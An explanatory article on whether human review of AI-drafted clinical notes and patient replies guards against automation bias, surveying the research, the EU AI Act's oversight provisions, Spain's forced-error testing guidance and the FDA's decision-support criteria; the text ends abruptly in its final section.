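# Human review as a legal safeguard against automation bias, and whether edit rates can show that it works

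## Human review and automation bias

Human review of AI output is a safety measure in which a person reads the output and can correct or reject it before it takes effect. It is one part of human oversight, which also includes monitoring an AI system, interpreting its output and stopping it if necessary. Several legal texts rely on it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether health professionals can review the basis of a program's advice when it decides whether the program is a medical device.

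All these rules depend on the person noticing when the output is wrong. Research on pilots, doctors and other users of automated aids gives good reason to doubt that they will. Anyone who sets up or inspects such a review therefore needs a way to tell whether it works. A signature shows only that somebody had the document open. Where the AI writes drafts, the software can report how often people change them before use, but it is far from obvious that this rate shows whether the review works.

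At a hypothetical clinic, an AI system records the conversation during each visit and drafts the visit note, the entry in the patient's record that sets out the complaint, the findings and the plan. Between visits, it drafts replies to messages that patients send through the clinic's website. No draft enters the record or goes to a patient until a doctor has opened it, changed it or left it as it is, and signed or sent it. The software logs every draft alongside its final version. The clinic's safety lead has to tell the management, and perhaps one day an inspector, whether the doctors' review protects patients.

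### Why the law relies on a person

The simplest reason for human review is to correct errors. Automated systems misclassify people and encounter situations their designers did not foresee, and a person may spot what the system cannot. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight while a system is running as potentially the most consequential kind, because someone can still step in before the output takes effect.

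Lawmakers also want somebody to answer for the result. A doctor who signs a note is answerable to the patient, the employer and the profession in a way that software is not. The person affected may also reasonably object to being handled by a machine alone, however accurate it is. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that the Act's concern with over-reliance may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if this allows occasional human error.

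Error correction is the only justification for human review that a count of errors could confirm or refute. A doctor who signs everything unread is still responsible for it. But accountability has little value if it means blaming reviewers for errors they had no real chance to catch, and the EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions. Review also shows a patient little respect if the reviewer would have sent anything.

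### Automation bias, complacency and aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. It produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the clinic's system drafts a reply telling a patient to keep taking a drug that the record lists as an allergy, and the doctor sends it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a patient mentions chest pain when climbing stairs, the draft note leaves it out, and the doctor neither records the symptom nor orders a test.

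Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argue that it occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention and the automated one gets too little. A doctor who signs a note while the next patient is already sitting down is complacent, whereas one who reads a sentence, half remembers something different and decides that the draft must be right shows automation bias in the narrower sense. The clinic can't distinguish these cases from its log, because both doctors leave the draft unchanged.

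People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. The French data protection authority, CNIL, describes both blind acceptance and rejection on principle in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), and warns that human intervention can make a system's results worse. A doctor at the clinic who distrusted the software and rewrote every draft would look very diligent in the log, even though some of the rewrites might introduce errors.

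### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. As airliners acquired computers that calculated routes and diagnosed faults, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the new mistakes that came with them. For *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. They describe the bias as a mental shortcut in which the pilot follows the computer's message without looking carefully at the instruments.

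*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier, describes a cleaner demonstration, in which 80 undergraduates did a simulated flight task. They tracked a moving target, watched gauges and reported points on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments never were. In six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. In six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

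The students followed the aid even though they believed it made mistakes. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes, the easiest precaution, may therefore achieve little. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. The aid improved average performance, but looking only at the average would miss that errors were concentrated where the aid failed.

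The medical evidence matters more here than evidence from students using a joystick, because it concerns professionals with patients. Goddard systematically reviewed it in a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), and published the review the same year with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. Four of the studies were similar enough to pool. Each compared clinicians who were shown erroneous computer output with clinicians who worked without it. The first group made wrong decisions in 231 of 427 cases and the second in 172 of 407. In the pooled estimate, the erroneous output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

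Three of the four studies concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms. In the fourth, which comes closest to the clinic's situation, staff looked for medication errors in infusion orders, some computer-generated and some handwritten. They missed 38 of 72 errors in the computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 in the handwritten ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Goddard calls the pooled analysis of the four studies small and indicative.

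Goddard considers the "negative consultation" a clearer measure. This is a case in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. In four further studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, 6% of answers changed from right to wrong after consultation and 12% changed from wrong to right, so the system did more good than harm. The measure is preferable because a wrong final answer doesn't prove that the system caused the error, since the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. Attributing an error to automation bias requires knowing what the person would have decided without the advice, which nobody knows in ordinary practice.

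More recent work suggests that expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the product did not exist, these figures measure deference to purported AI advice and don't show how radiologists would perform with a working tool.

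Some researchers have tested for automation bias and not found it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. Part of what passes for automation bias may be deference to advice, whoever gives it. The distinction makes no difference to a patient who receives a wrong reply, but the results suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting and that the clinic cannot assume a figure from the literature holds for its own doctors.

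### What makes people over-rely

The causes of automation bias are less settled than the effect itself. According to Goddard, it depends mainly on how much people trust the system relative to their own judgement, and anything that strains their attention makes them rely on the system more. Heavy workload and time pressure do this because checking takes attention that people need elsewhere. One study, however, found that harder cases made readers inspect the data more closely. The interface also matters. Clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently, and people relied on advice more sensibly when each item came with its own current confidence level.

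Findings on training conflict. One study suggested that it reduces commission errors, and another that it makes no difference. Holding people accountable for their decisions increased their vigilance in two studies. It had no effect in a third, although participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. If that result holds more widely, writing accountability into a job description will not do much by itself.

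Greater reliability is desirable, but it can also make users complacent. Several of the studies that Goddard reviewed found more complacency with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable, and sometimes better human performance with less reliable ones. If the clinic's supplier improves the product, the drafts will contain fewer errors, but the doctors may become worse at catching those that remain.

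As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, no single organisation controls all of this. Under the AI Act, the provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It designs the interface and writes the instructions. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, sets the workload and trains the staff. In the example, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

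### Why a draft is harder to check than a recommendation

Most of this research concerns simple advice, such as a warning, a diagnosis or a category, which a person either accepts or rejects. Their choice is easy to see afterwards. But a visit note may contain dozens of statements, and the doctor can keep most of them and change a few, so the note as a whole can't be classed as accepted or rejected. A doctor may also edit the punctuation and the greeting but leave a wrong dose unchanged.

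Omissions are even harder to notice than errors such as a wrong dose, because a missing symptom leaves no visible gap on the page. To notice one, the doctor has to recall the visit and compare that memory with the text. The students in Skitka's study had gauges in front of them that were always right, but a doctor finishing notes at the end of the afternoon relies on memories of several patients, and reading a coherent account of one visit may well influence what the doctor remembers of it.

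*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation, particularly from a large language model (a system that generates text), reduces the effort people put into thinking of an alternative and so makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. The trial is evidence that such systems can mislead trained people, but it does not show that fluency was the reason.

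### Nominal and real review

Review is nominal when it formally takes place but would not change a wrong output. Sometimes reviewers lack the power to change it. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied it, according to the EDPS. In other cases, reviewers have that power but seldom use it. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

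Officers' frequent agreement with the tool in the Durham case doesn't establish automation bias, because they would also have agreed often with a tool that was usually right. The EDPS presents the case as a classic example, but to tell whether it is, one would have to look at the cases in which the tool was wrong. Likewise, a long run of unchanged drafts at the clinic could mean that the doctors were careless or that the drafts were good.

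Real review requires a reviewer who is able and authorised to change the output, and who catches a known and sufficient share of its consequential errors. A consequential error is an error or omission, such as a missing allergy, that could lead to harm or a wrong decision if it stays in the draft. A misspelt street name usually doesn't qualify. Because the share must be known, a clinic that has never measured it cannot yet claim that its review is real, even if its doctors catch nearly everything.

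The clinic could offer its edit rate as evidence, meaning the share of AI drafts that users change before signing or sending them. It could add the edit distance, which measures how much text changed between the draft and the final version. Or it could try to establish the detection rate, which is the share of drafts with a consequential error in which the reviewer corrects it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as examples of performance indicators for oversight, which are similar to the detection rate and the edit rate respectively. The clinic's software can calculate an edit rate from its log without anyone knowing which drafts were wrong. Calculating a detection rate requires that knowledge, so either an independent reader must find the errors or the clinic must use seeded errors,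 which testers place in drafts on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches them.

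## What the EU AI Act requires

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias in Article 14, on human oversight. But Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission has estimated make up 5% to 15% of the AI systems on the European market. A clinic or an inspector therefore has to find out how the Act classifies a system before asking what its reviewers must be able to do.

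### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* begins with two questions: whether the software is an AI system as the Act defines it, and what purpose its provider intends for it. A program built on a language model will meet the definition, but the intended purpose matters more. The provider sets that purpose in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material.

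*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two routes to high-risk status. The first covers products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the rules before it goes on the market.

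A component can be a safety component even if its purpose isn't safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that tunes a household gas appliance to burn efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold room or a higher bill. Failure here includes a wrong output as well as a crash.

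The second route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. It covers systems that rank job applicants, for example. Health care isn't one of the eight areas, but the list includes some related uses, such as prioritising emergency calls, pricing health insurance and deciding who is eligible for essential public services.

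A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a competent person checks everything it produces. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change the purpose of a system or the area in which people use it, and a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

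### The exceptions and "proper human review"

Article 6(3) provides an exception only for the uses listed in Annex III. A provider may treat such a system as not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming files into fixed folders; improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed; detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them; or prepares for an assessment, for instance by searching and indexing documents. A system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, stays high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions.

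The second condition covers software that improves work a person has already completed, such as a tool that polishes a letter the doctor has written. The clinic's software instead writes the first draft, which the doctor then improves. A provider who sold similar drafting software for an Annex III use, such as decisions on benefits, could therefore not rely on this condition.

Only the third condition depends on review. It covers a system that looks for patterns or deviations and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The usual example is a program that checks a teacher's past grades for inconsistencies, after which a person decides whether a discrepancy means anything. The European Commission explains in its draft that "proper" review should be meaningful and comprehensive, and that the reviewer should weigh the program's result together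 with everything that went into the original assessment. To make this possible, the program should give information about a discrepancy and not merely flag it. This is a sensible description of good review, but it provides no way to tell whether a particular reviewer meets it.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the Act because a person may defer to a system that its provider meant only as support. Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, and no authority checks the claim in advance. Once a provider has claimed the exception, the system is no longer high-risk, so the Act's warning about automation bias doesn't apply to it, even though the exemption may depend on people reviewing the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to address the bias explicitly when they assess their own systems.

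The Commission's later draft guidelines narrow the gap somewhat. They call for a strict reading of all four conditions, under which a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case cannot count as merely preparatory. Providers must also document their assessment, register the system and give authorities the assessment on request. But they do not have to show that the "proper" review in the third condition catches errors.

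Article 6 required the Commission to issue guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May and consulted on it until 23 June, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*. The final version will not be binding, but most businesses would be unwise to ignore it.

### Is the clinic's drafting tool covered?

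Software that only turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a record is probably not high-risk under the Act. Writing up visits is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, so the classification depends on whether the software is a medical device. Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and software that supplies information for such decisions generally needs a third-party assessment. There is a good case for treating a tool that records what the doctor and patient said as clerical, but not one that proposes a diagnosis or a dose.

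The replies to patients are harder to classify. Some drafts only confirm an appointment, but one that tells a patient to keep taking a drug contains treatment advice, whatever the supplier calls the product. The safety lead should ask the supplier in writing whether the software is a medical device, what risk class it is in, and whether the supplier considers it high-risk under the AI Act. The safety lead should also compare the answer with the sales brochure. If the clinic later used the tool for something the supplier never intended, such as deciding which patients need emergency care, the clinic could itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

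A safety component has to be part of a product that the Annex I laws cover. Free-standing office software is not part of any such product, so the tool does not qualify, even though a wrong dose in a message endangers a patient. Two programs could therefore produce the same dangerous sentence, and the Act would require human oversight for only one of them. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that whether a design invites over-reliance does not affect the classification.

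Buying the tool as part of a larger package could change whether the high-risk rules apply to it. Under the European Commission's draft, components that together serve a high-risk use count as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. A note-drafting module that fed an emergency triage module might therefore come under the high-risk rules too.

Even if the tool is not high-risk, Article 4, which applies to AI systems generally, requires the clinic to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The clinic need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It may also have good reasons to follow Article 14 voluntarily, since its doctors are just as likely to miss an error in a tool that is not high-risk, and an inspector will want to know what standard the clinic set itself.

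### The 2026 amendments and the new dates

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them to two fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I, including medical devices

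The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the official record of its June vote, gives this number for the final act, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the regulation under the same number as in force. It took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Older guides that give 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems are out of date.

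Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, so the Act's high-risk rules apply to them directly. The amendments moved only machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly and product law must include the corresponding requirements. But the amendments also allow the Commission to limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for Section A products. It may do so only where product law already protects people equally well or better, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027.

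This could affect human oversight of medical AI, because the first range includes Article 14. Article 26, which sets out the duties of hospitals and other deployers, is in neither range. A future act might therefore exempt manufacturers of AI-based devices from some oversight requirements without changing hospitals' duties.

The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception is likely to apply to a tool inside a medical product.

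The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for public hospitals. Drafting software built on language models tends to change often, so a supplier that relies on this concession should be able to explain why its updates are not significant.

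### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, has five paragraphs, which the 2026 amendments did not change. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. This duty applies to the product, including its interface. A program that showed the doctor a finished note with no way to check it against the conversation would be hard to defend under this paragraph.

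Under the second paragraph, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise when people misuse the system in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Given decades of research on automation bias, a provider could reasonably foresee that busy doctors will sign some drafts after only a glance.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If the clinic's tool were high-risk, its provider might link each statement in the note to the matching moment in the recording, and might advise the clinic to set aside time for review, which the clinic would have to schedule itself.

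The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
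- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Item (b) covers automation bias. The system must be provided to the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act terms "automation bias". This applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which would include most clinical advice software.

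A doctor can easily override a drafting tool by deleting a sentence, but making sure the doctor notices which sentence to delete is much harder. The Act clearly covers the reviewer's ability and authority to change the output. It contains little about whether the reviewer catches enough of the errors, beyond the word "effectively" in the first paragraph.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by matching faces against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is a large one because people in those areas can lose their liberty over a false match.

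The Act requires the two people to verify the match separately, which helps make their checks independent, but it does not require either of them to form a view before seeing the machine's suggestion. If the same suggestion sways both of them, the second check adds much less than it seems to.

### What the deployer and the provider must do

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's online edition, requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority means that a junior doctor must be free to reject a draft without asking anyone. The Act doesn't define support, but a doctor with ten minutes to sign forty notes seems to lack it.

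Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A clinic could cite this if an inspector objected to its staffing, but the argument would be weak if the staffing made the measures impossible to carry out.

The deployer must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. A clinic that tests its reviewers and finds that they miss most dangerous errors may therefore have to act on that finding. The duty to monitor still applies if managers decide that it is safer not to test, and a patient's lawyer would probably ask why they had not tested.

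Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people too.

A policy that mentions oversight does not prove much. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that should trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. With this evidence, a clinic can show who was responsible and what they did, but not how many errors the reviewer let through when nothing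 seemed abnormal.

Three further obligations on providers bear on review. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically, but it specifies the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. Article 13 requires instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data once the system is on the market, and some of that data may come from deployers.

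None of these provisions clearly requires a provider to store each draft alongside the version the user signed. A clinic that wants to study edits should therefore ask for this when it negotiates the contract. The monitoring plan will not have to follow a compulsory template, because the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose one. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

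The Act sets no detection rate that reviewers must reach, no minimum or maximum edit rate, no reading time per draft, and no limit on how many drafts one person may approve in an hour. Article 15's accuracy requirement applies to the system, not its reviewers. The oversight and logging duties include a few numbers, such as the two people who must verify a biometric match and the six months for which logs must be kept, but none of them measures whether a reviewer catches errors. The Act therefore gives suppliers no basis for advertising an edit rate as "AI Act compliant".

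### Awareness of the bias or less of it

The Act sets no number, so much depends on how one reads the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier make two criticisms of the wording. The first is that it requires awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it, and either can occur without the other. A clinic that halves its doctors' paperwork may well make them less prone to over-reliance without teaching them anything about it. A doctor may also be fully aware of automation bias after a lecture on it and still sign a wrong note at seven in the evening.

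The second criticism is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a matching duty can plausibly be read into Article 26. They argue that because lawmakers cared enough about the bias to name it, the "competence, training and support" that deployers owe their reviewers should include help with it, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

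One concern about Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that providers will treat its provision on automation bias as a simple duty to notify and put a warning in the manual. One response relies on the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph. If oversight must be effective, the measures that support it must work, and somebody has to check whether they do. On this view, a provider cannot defend itself by pointing to a warning if users still trusted the system as much as before.

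The text can reasonably be read literally, as requiring only that people be enabled to remain aware of a *possible* tendency, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The drafters could require a definite result when they wanted one, as in the fifth paragraph, under which the deployer may not act until two people have confirmed the match. An earlier European Parliament opinion referred to safeguards to "overcome" automation bias, but the Act does not include that language. The first paragraph, too, requires only that the system be designed so that people *can* oversee it effectively, which does not guarantee that they always will.

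Fairness to providers supports the same conclusion. A provider can't see how tired the doctors are, and breaches can bring substantial fines. It would be harsh to punish a provider for missing a target that the law never stated, particularly when researchers disagree about what reduces automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier concede that the Act's cautious wording may reflect the state of the science. They also warn that a provider worried about over-reliance might design a system that keeps prompting users to doubt its output. Users would then reject good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

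The literal reading correctly implies that a provider does not guarantee every reviewer's performance, and that one missed error is not in itself a breach. That does not make a warning sufficient, since the students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong advice despite being warned. To test whether people can oversee a system effectively, one can give trained users realistic drafts with known errors and count how many errors they find. If nearly all the users miss nearly all the errors, the design has failed even on the literal reading.

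No court has been able to decide the point because the duties do not yet apply. An authority that adopted the stricter reading would also find it hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular lapse. Even full compliance with Articles 14 and 26 would not settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, especially after the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment.

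### Official guidance on testing oversight

The most concrete official suggestion comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), whose guideline on human oversight recommends a "forced error" mode as a response to the provision on automation bias. In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how people respond. The provider supplies the function, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and for training.

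One of AESIA's examples is an insulin pump whose doses a doctor must approve. In the test, the system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The clinic could run a similar test with a draft reply that recommends a drug the patient is allergic to.

AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live operation could lead to a real one, such as a wrong dose of insulin. But doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result shows what they can catch rather than what they usually catch. AESIA does not specify how many errors to plant or what score counts as a pass.

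The guideline also recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. This goes further than the text of Article 12, and a clinic needs this record to calculate an edit rate. The guideline, which AESIA developed with companies in a Spanish pilot scheme, is not legally binding, and it describes the forced error mode as something a system "may" include. Still, it shows that a national authority believes deployers can test awareness of automation bias, which fits the stricter reading better than the view that a notice is enough.

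There is less guidance at European level. The Commission's draft guidelines deal with classification and, apart from their remarks on "proper" review, do not explain how to test a reviewer. The amended Article 96 provides for further guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover the oversight duties of both providers and deployers.

Harmonised standards may matter more in practice. These are technical documents from the European standards bodies, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, deals with logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as still in development in December 2025, and in July 2026 lawmakers cited the delay to the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

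Laux and Ruschemeier would like the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. A checklist could establish that the clinic gives its doctors enough time and a usable screen, but not that the doctors catch a wrong dose.

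## What the FDA's decision-support guidance requires

In the United States, designing software for human review can take it out of medical device regulation, whereas adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. One condition is that the software lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that qualifies is called non-device decision support.

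The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the section. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. The statute also lets the health secretary bring a type of software back under the device rules, after notice and a period for comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

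### The four criteria

A software function must meet all four criteria to escape the definition of a device:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
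3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by its inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory and a radiologist's written report are both medical information. The stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and the scan that the radiologist read is an image. The FDA says the relevance of patient information should rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines.

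Criterion 3 concerns who receives the advice and how directive it is. A list of treatment options for a doctor meets the criterion, and so does a warning that a prescribed drug conflicts with a recorded allergy. Advice for patients or their carers fails it. A specific diagnosis or treatment directive also fails, because the FDA considers that it goes beyond supporting the professional's decision. However, the agency now tolerates some such outputs.

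### What the fourth criterion requires

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
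- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data

The recommendation applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more their product is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will consider it a device.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much the disclosure matters. One program lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It doesn't count as a device because it identifies the guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and flags missing information. Another program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users are expected to have enough time and training. It is still a device because doctors can't tell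 which information it used from the record, whether the validation data were properly independent, or which variables drove the result.

The 2026 guidance asks developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading the user. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome this because they found the disclosures in the previous version virtually impossible to provide. A doctor checking a recommendation probably needs the facts about the patient more than a description of the training data. But a short explanation helps the doctor catch an error only if it includes the fact that would expose it.

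Language models don't fit this scheme well. A model can cite a guideline to support its advice, but the model generates the citation too, and it may be wrong. Its explanation may also not reflect how it produced the advice. The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" as a method that a developer might summarise, but doesn't otherwise discuss AI. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how AI products could meet the criteria.

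Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails Criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. But the FDA gives no general time limit. A program that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours is a device, while a similar program that predicts future risk without that 24-hour window may escape enforcement. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody can tell where the cutoff lies between the two.

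The FDA considers how urgent the decision is but not the reviewer's workload. In its examples of qualifying software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the sources. The developer assumes this, but it depends on the hospital. The software may still qualify when the doctor using it is overloaded, even though that doctor is in much the same position as one responding to an alarm.

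The FDA defines automation bias essentially as researchers do, including errors of both commission and omission. The agency considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a professional can review the advice independently. Unlike the AI Act, the guidance has no provision for keeping users aware of the bias.

Developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their product meets Criterion 4. The FDA doesn't specify which cases, how many people should take part or what result is good enough. A simple test would check whether doctors can find and understand the explanation. A more demanding test would include wrong recommendations, as AESIA's forced error mode does, and only that kind would give even an approximate detection rate. A hospital told that a product did well in usability testing should therefore ask what the participants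 had to do.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Legal commentators disagree about whether the 2026 revision removed the discussion of automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes the FDA as removing it, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the FDA as moving it. A comparison of the documents shows that the FDA moved the definition but removed part of the reasoning around it.

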